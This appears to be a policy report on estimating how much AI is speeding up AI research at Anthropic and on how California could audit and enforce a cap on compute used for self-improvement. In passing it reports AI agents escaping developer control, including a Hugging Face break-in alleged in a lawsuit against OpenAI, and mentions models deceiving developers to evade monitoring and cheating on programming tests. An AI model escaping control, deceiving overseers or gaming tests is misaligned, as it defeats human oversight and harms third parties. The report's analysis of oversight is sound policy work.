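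### Why more code does not mean equally faster research

Companies often describe automation by counting code. Claude had written 80% of Anthropic's new code by May, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

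Even if every new line were as good as the old ones, research would not become eight times faster, because researchers do more than write code. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster (*p* = 0.8, *k* = 10), those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 20 hours would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

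In the formula, *p* is a share of the time the work took before AI, which can be very different from the share of code that AI writes. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI now writes 80% of that code ten times faster, *p* is only 0.4 and the work as a whole speeds up about 1.6 times.

Scarce compute lowers the result further. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if they work faster without more chips, their experiments mostly wait longer to run. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of research rises roughly with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. On that assumption, researchers who work 3.6 times faster with the same chips only double the speed of research.

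Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. In Kwa's basic model, a researcher's output grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increased and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, each researcher achieves about 2.8 times as much. With Greenblatt's exponents, overall progress is then about 1.8 times as fast.

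Kwa's 2.8 is higher than the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law, which is two if coding took half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law assumes people keep doing the same mix of tasks, while Kwa lets them do more of whatever AI has sped up. Kwa's assumption seems realistic. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them.

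Kwa's estimate is weakest on the quality of the extra code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become moderately wordier, each researcher's gain falls to about twofold. Staff may also write programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times and notes that some colleagues disagree.

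Asking the staff directly is no more reliable. Programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, but METR (2026) reported in February that some developers in a repeat of the trial dreaded having to work without AI and chose which tasks to include accordingly. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate its benefit.

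In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a team or its leaders would find useful). The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the models' progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the evaluators worked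 from records and did not try the unreleased models.

The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison includes unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them.

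The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, because test scores have no natural unit and a ten-point gain may be harder at one level than at another. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

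When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is unclear how far the result applies to messier work, a limit Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Separately, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

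Outsiders cannot check the whole argument because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify but said the details could help other laboratories go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

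### How much of the change comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

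Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic needs compute for experiments as well as for training the finished model. If AI made researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to buy them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. AI alone would then have made progress less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

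The share of the speed-up credited to AI depends partly on how one counts added chips. If Anthropic added chips because its researchers suddenly had more ideas to test, one could credit AI with some of what those chips achieved. The distinction still matters to a legislature. Tadepalli thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute, because much of the speed-up depends on that compute.

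*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) runs the calculation in the other direction, from the company's overall speed to that of its researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If experiments matter as much as researchers in finding better methods, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate at which methods improve.

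Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Kwa's July estimate was only about 2.5. The models improved between July and October, but most of the gap probably comes from the different methods. If Cotra is right, researchers could already be working far faster than the company's overall progress suggests.

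### Why Google DeepMind reported something different

Google DeepMind said in October that its internal index of model ability had kept rising at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article by the news site Decrypt. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

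The 88% figure is compatible with a large speed-up because it measures how many changes people work on, not how long they spend on them. Suppose that 100 code changes used to take an hour each and that people now have to work on 88 of them. At 15 minutes each, they take 22 hours, and coding is about 4.5 times faster. At 54 minutes each, they take 79 hours, and coding is only about 1.3 times faster.

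The steady index is stronger evidence, and it does not necessarily contradict METR's finding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could differ in how much research they automate or in how well their models do it. They also use different indexes, which could explain part of the gap.

AI could also be making a real contribution even if the index rises at a steady rate. Suppose research has become harder, so that progress would have slowed by a third without AI, but AI makes it 1.5 times faster. The index would then rise at the same rate as before. Research acceleration would be 1.5 compared with progress without AI, but nobody could see that by comparing this year with last year. METR's estimate has the same limitation because it also starts from a comparison with the past.

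This could explain a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. In an interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Newer models may also have changed the situation since October. But the remark doesn't fit well with the company's explanation that Argon's score came from compute and investment. The October findings deserve more weight until the company publishes new figures, because they rest on measurements and the interview included none.

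### What time horizons and forecasts add

METR also tracks time horizons, the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

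Models have therefore improved faster than the long-run trend, but this does not show why. More compute could have the same effect as AI research assistants. METR's results also leave out the models that companies keep for internal use.

Estimates for single models can be very rough. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because most of the tasks had become too easy for the model. At the current doubling rate, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR has since introduced harder tasks, which should make the estimates more precise until those tasks also become too easy.

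On November 10 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who worked on the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that is METR's estimate for Anthropic, published five days earlier, the forecast relies mainly on one company's data and adds no independent evidence of a speed-up.

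### Why more data may not end the dispute

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought experts together in July 2025 to discuss how far AI could automate its own development. CSET published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026, before any of these measurements. The report's account of current practice has held up well. It said companies were already using AI to speed up research, relied on it more as models improved, and often used new models internally before releasing them. It also warned of a possible "major strategic surprise", described existing benchmarks as insufficient and called for better access to company data.

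The experts disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. CSET attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works and warns that new data may not resolve it. The dispute over Anthropic is similar. METR and Tadepalli both accept that the company sped up, but they disagree about how much each factor contributed because they treat experiment compute differently.

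Forecasts depend on similar assumptions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Someone who accepts the doubling could still expect it to fade if they think new ideas get harder to find very quickly, but would expect progress to get even faster if they think automated researchers can make up for that. A few more months of scores might be consistent with both views.

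### Whether these measures could trigger a legal limit

Suppose a law imposed a limit when a developer's models improved at more than a set multiple of their earlier pace. The table shows whether each of METR's four figures for the change in pace would trigger the limit if the multiple were 1.5 or 2.

| Analysis | Estimated change in pace | Limit at 1.5 times | Limit at 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
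| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | Applies | Does not apply |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Lowest result from other assumptions | 1.1 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Highest result from other assumptions | 2.9 | Applies | Applies |

The outcome depends on technical choices that experts can reasonably disagree about. A company would pick the analysis that kept it under the cap, and the state would have trouble proving that analysis wrong in court. The law could prescribe one method, which would make the result predictable but no more accurate.

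The estimate also changes quickly as new models arrive. It rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the newest internal models were included, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. A regulator who could see only released models might therefore find no lasting acceleration.

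The law could produce a false alarm if a company sped up for reasons other than AI. After a slow year, for example, a company might hire a strong team and double its pace with little help from AI, and the law would then restrict its use of AI in research. Asking regulators to establish the cause first would avoid this, but METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and could give only a tentative estimate of AI's contribution.

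Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold without identifying it. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it put the central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believed it already had.

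A law could miss other cases even if companies measured honestly. The Institute for Progress described one in which automation only keeps progress on its usual trend. If models became much better at choosing research questions, benchmarks with clear answers might not show the improvement. Trends also take time to establish. METR's estimate rests on about a year of scores after October 2025, and a company can build several new models in a year.

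Time horizons would be easier to use because evaluators can test a model without estimating how fast the company would have progressed otherwise. But they measure ability, so they suit a capability threshold better than a rule about pace. One critic of OpenAI proposed stopping at a two-month horizon, which is 320 hours at 160 working hours a month. At the current rate, public models would go from 27 hours to that horizon in about 13 months. If the estimate is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, the date could be many months earlier or later.

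None of these measures is steady and precise enough to impose a limit automatically. Several of them together could still support a decision by an agency that had to explain its reasons, especially if they agreed. They could also trigger milder requirements much earlier. An estimate of 1.5 might be enough to require more testing and fuller reports, since a false alarm would take up some of a company's staff time. A ban on self-improvement would need much stronger evidence, because a mistake could stop useful research for months.

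## How compliance with a cap could be checked

To enforce a compute-share cap, California would need to know how much compute a developer used and how much of that went to self-improvement. It would not have to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Machines record most of what an auditor needs to work out total compute, but the amount that went to self-improvement depends on people's judgement about what each piece of work was for.

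### Measuring the total

A data centre's scheduling software assigns chips to jobs, such as a training run, an experiment or a copy of a model that answers customers. It can record which team started each job, how many chips the job used and for how long. A job that uses 5,000 chips for 48 hours takes 240,000 chip-hours, and adding up all the jobs gives the developer's total.

An auditor can compare that total with records of chip purchases, cloud rentals and electricity use. Suppliers have their own copies of these records, so a developer would find it hard to falsify them all. But the comparison would miss a data centre the auditor didn't know about, or chips that a partner company ran for the developer.

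The law would also have to specify whether a developer's total computing capacity includes idle chips. Suppose a developer has a million chip-hours available each day and uses 800,000. A 20% cap would allow 200,000 for self-improvement if idle chips count and 160,000 if they don't. If they count, the developer could raise its allowance by buying cheap old chips and leaving them switched off.

Chips also differ in speed. Suppose half the million chip-hours come from new chips that do three times as many operations an hour as the old ones. If the developer ran all its self-improvement work on the new chips, that work could use 20% of its chip-hours but 30% of its operations. Counting operations would solve this, but operations are harder to measure than chip-hours.

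### Deciding what each job was for

A team of agents running experiments for the next model clearly belongs under the cap, and a model answering a bank's customers clearly does not, but many jobs are harder to classify.

A developer may use the same copies of a model for customers and its own researchers, and the scheduler may record all that work as one job. To divide the job, the company needs a log of who sent each request and how much processing it took. If the job uses 100,000 chip-hours, staff requests take 30% of them, and half of that 30% goes to building the next model, then 15,000 chip-hours count towards the cap. Somebody still has to decide how to count a researcher's request to fix software that both customers and the training team use. Exempting all customer work would be simpler, but a company could then have an affiliate pose as a customer and order training data.

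An experiment can also have two purposes. Suppose researchers train a small model to stop cheating on programming tests, which makes it both safer and a better programmer. The experiment takes 10,000 chip-hours on a day when the company has already used 195,000 of the 200,000 it is allowed. If the experiment counts in full, the company breaks the cap. If half of it counts, the company is exactly at the limit, and if safety work is exempt, it has 5,000 chip-hours to spare.

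Counting mixed work in full is the hardest rule to abuse, but it discourages safety research. Whichever rule it chooses, the state should make teams label each job before it starts, so that nobody can relabel work after seeing the month's total. Honest people will still disagree about some labels. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a cap had the same exemption, a company could defend many doubtful labels.

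An auditor cannot read every job's code, but can check a sample. If 2% of jobs have the wrong label, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabeled job. A company could evade this check by hiding a lot of research in one large job. If that job were one of 10,000 but used 5% of all compute, the sample would have only a 1.5% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore pick 150 chip-hours at random and examine the jobs they belong to, which would find the large job more than 99.9% of the time. The auditor would still need to understand the code well enough to see that the job's label was wrong.

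### Monthly reports and corrections

Senator Becker's bill would require monthly reports on compute. If the cap applied to the monthly average, a company could devote all its chips to self-improvement for six days out of 30 and none for the rest of the month. A daily limit would prevent such bursts but would also catch harmless variation, so a weekly limit might be a reasonable compromise.

Auditors will sometimes find mistakes months later, and the state could then subtract the excess from a future allowance. If a company averaged 230,000 chip-hours a day for 30 days under a limit of 200,000, it would exceed the limit by 900,000 chip-hours in total. Subtracting that excess over the next 30 days would reduce its allowance to 170,000 a day. But the company would have had its results early, and it might deliberately go over the limit to beat a rival's release. The state would therefore need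 to penalize deliberate violations and reserve subtraction for honest mistakes.

### How growth and better methods loosen a cap

A 20% cap would let a hypothetical developer with a million chip-hours a day use 200,000 of them on capped work. If the developer tripled its compute within a year, the permitted amount would also triple, to 600,000. To hold it at 200,000, the state would have to lower the cap to about 6.7%.

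Suppose that in the same year the developer's engineers also cut the compute a typical experiment needs to 40% of what it was. Each chip-hour then supports 2.5 times as many experiments, so even a fixed amount of compute becomes a looser limit.

| | Cap | Permitted chip-hours a day | Chip-hours the same research would have needed a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 20% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
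| End of the year, same percentage | 20% | 600,000 | 1,500,000 |
| End of the year, same chip-hours | 6.7% | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| End of the year, same research | 2.7% | 80,000 | 200,000 |

The company could do 7.5 times as much research under an unchanged 20% cap. The state can work out the 6.7% from the company's accounts, but to work out the 2.7% it also has to estimate how much more efficient the research has become. Inspectors could estimate this by having the company repeat a few old experiments with its new methods. The result would depend on which experiments the inspectors chose, and the company would know better than the inspectors which ones had improved most.

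### Who would do the checking

Two California laws, both approved on September 9, 2026, create groups of outside checkers. One of them, SB 813, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for choosing independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company may pay market rates to the organization that assesses it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company also cannot control the organization, and the organization cannot depend on the company for its operations or management.

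AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out certain audits without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take on a company if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

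A cap passed as an ordinary statute in 2027 would take effect on the day the SB 813 criteria are due, and the agency might still have to consider applications after that. Companies could have to file reports before any verification organization was ready to check them, and a year before auditors had to register. The legislature could bring the criteria and registration dates forward, or require the reports first and impose the cap later.

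Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, so Becker's bill would have to add that requirement. SB 813 explicitly leaves the choice to the company, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law's framework voluntary.

Checking compliance would also take both accounting skill and AI expertise. SB 813 calls for expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, which would help little in reconciling electricity bills with chip-hours. The audits in AB 1405 are closer to what checking a cap would require, because they examine the internal controls a company uses to comply with state law. AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, so accounting firms might take on such work. An accounting firm could check the totals while a verification organization judged what the experiments were for.

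The payment rules stop a company from paying extra for a good result, but a company that chooses its own evaluator can still hire a more lenient one the next year. Having the state assign evaluators, which the November report suggests considering, would address this conflict of interest.

### What evaluators can see inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside AI companies by agreement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

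Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. It also redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. A compliance report without compute figures would be useless to a regulator, so the state would need the full version even if the public saw only a summary.

Redaction sometimes removes less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot also shows that four competitors will let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, at least for a month.

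OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessments cover the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems, but not how the company divides its compute. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment within agreed limits, which Apollo may explain publicly.

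The nonprofit research laboratory Transluce has published its terms in more detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a cap on self-improvement would most concern. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to a state regulator.

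Transluce says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of assessors but also thinks the programme falls short of that promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

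Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Evaluators can also depend on AI companies financially. For its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

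None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey suggests that it is willing to embarrass its hosts. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A law requiring that access would remove this power, but the evaluators' close friendships would remain, so the state might want to rotate evaluators between companies.

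### What the state could check itself

SB 53 gives California little practice in checking compliance. The law requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that they do. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A compute report would be easy to falsify under such a system, since journalists rarely see a company's scheduling records.

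*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favourable view. It describes the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. The guide says California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. A cap would be one such response, but it would depend on the evaluation arrangements that the state has yet to strengthen.

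SB 53 requires developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models. Developers could submit full compute accounts through the same channel, which would address some of their worries about competitors. A summary of compute use would not be enough, because an inspector has to trace the total back to individual jobs.

The office would also need people who can do that. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Cal OES, which suggests the state can recruit specialists. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. California and the companies it wanted to inspect would be competing for the same small group of experts.

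### What other evidence could add

Compute records are the only direct evidence of a developer's share, but they show little about why a job ran. Other sources can help explain why, and a company breaking the cap would have to hide the evidence in each of them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What a company could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | How many chip-hours each job used | A job's real purpose, or chips outside the records |
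| Logs of internal model use | Who used which model, when and for what | Work on an unlogged copy or through a contractor |
| Staff interviews | Who directs the research and why a team ran an experiment | Projects known only to people the evaluators never meet |
| Whistleblower reports | Deliberate mislabelling or a secret project | Projects that very few employees know about |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | How the company uses it, or a stronger model |

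Logs would be most useful for enforcing a waiting period. If a new model has to wait 75 days and the log shows that the model wrote training data for its successor on day 20, the company has broken the rule, however little compute it used. For a compute-share cap, logs help to divide a model's compute between customers and researchers when both use it. The logs are very long, so an inspector would probably need AI to search them.

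The value of interviews depends on whom assessors can talk to. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on a pre-approved list and contacts Apollo Research's assessors has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing", and also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. To check compliance with a cap, inspectors should choose whom to interview, starting with the people who label the largest jobs.

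Surveys are a weaker substitute. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and for the wording and level of detail of its questions. Even with better questions, an engineer could honestly misjudge how much of a team's compute went to self-improvement.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company deliberately left out of its records, which no audit of those records would find. But a lack of reports is only weak evidence of compliance, because an engineer may see a job's code without knowing what label the finance team gave it. A law could help by letting staff see the labels on the jobs they run.

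Capability tests cannot show whether a company stayed within the 20% cap, and testing just before release comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Inspectors could still use tests to decide where to look. If a developer's models suddenly improved much faster while its reported self-improvement stayed flat, the state would have good reason to examine the accounts, although the company might have found a better method.

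## Whether California could enforce a cap

To enforce a cap, California would need the power to act on what it finds when it checks a developer's accounts. The state can already sue AI companies under SB 53, its law on frontier developers, and under older laws that apply to every business. None of these laws limits how much AI research companies may automate, so a cap would need a new statute, which companies could challenge in federal court.

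### What SB 53 allows

SB 53 covers some activity inside companies as well as public releases. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from models its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

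The developer must send Cal OES confidential risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have caused any of these, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report it. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

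SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An engineer who runs experiments might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report violations to a government agency. A statute creating a cap could extend SB 53's stronger protection to anyone who sees how the company uses its chips.

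Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

Nothing in SB 53 authorises a cap. Cal OES can receive and review reports, but it cannot order a company to stop anything, and a state agency has only the powers the legislature gives it. The closest thing to a limit is a company's duty to follow its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to pause research at a certain threshold, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for breaking that promise. But the company could weaken the promise first if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

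### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI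 told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The complaint mentions the race towards recursive self-improvement as one reason safeguards are essential. But the alleged violations are unsafe testing and misleading statements, and a company could commit both without automating any research.

Bonta relies on two old laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, court orders to end them, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

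In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted documents.

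The size of the penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading marketing materials.

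The suit shows that California can act against an AI company without a law written for AI. Eight other states took the same approach on October 14, when they sued OpenAI under their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*).

But lawsuits are slow. Bonta filed 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the company in the earlier example builds a new model generation every 120 days. A judge can issue a preliminary order within weeks, but the full case could take years. A California nuisance suit over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. These laws also fit excessive self-improvement poorly, since a company could use too much compute on it without harming anyone or lying.

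### Whether federal law would override a cap

Federal law overrides state law if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Congress has not passed a law that displaces state limits on AI development.

President Trump has tried to discourage such limits without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force needs a legal ground for each suit. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

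In July the administration proposed further action against state laws it considers ideological (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The proposal singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed. It would be hard to object to a cap as ideological, because a cap does not regulate what a model tells its users.

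Congress is the greater threat to a cap. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), which would almost certainly include a cap on self-improvement. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

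The words "targeting the development of AI models" might leave the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law in place, because both apply to every business. If so, California could still sue an AI company after an accident but could not limit the research beforehand.

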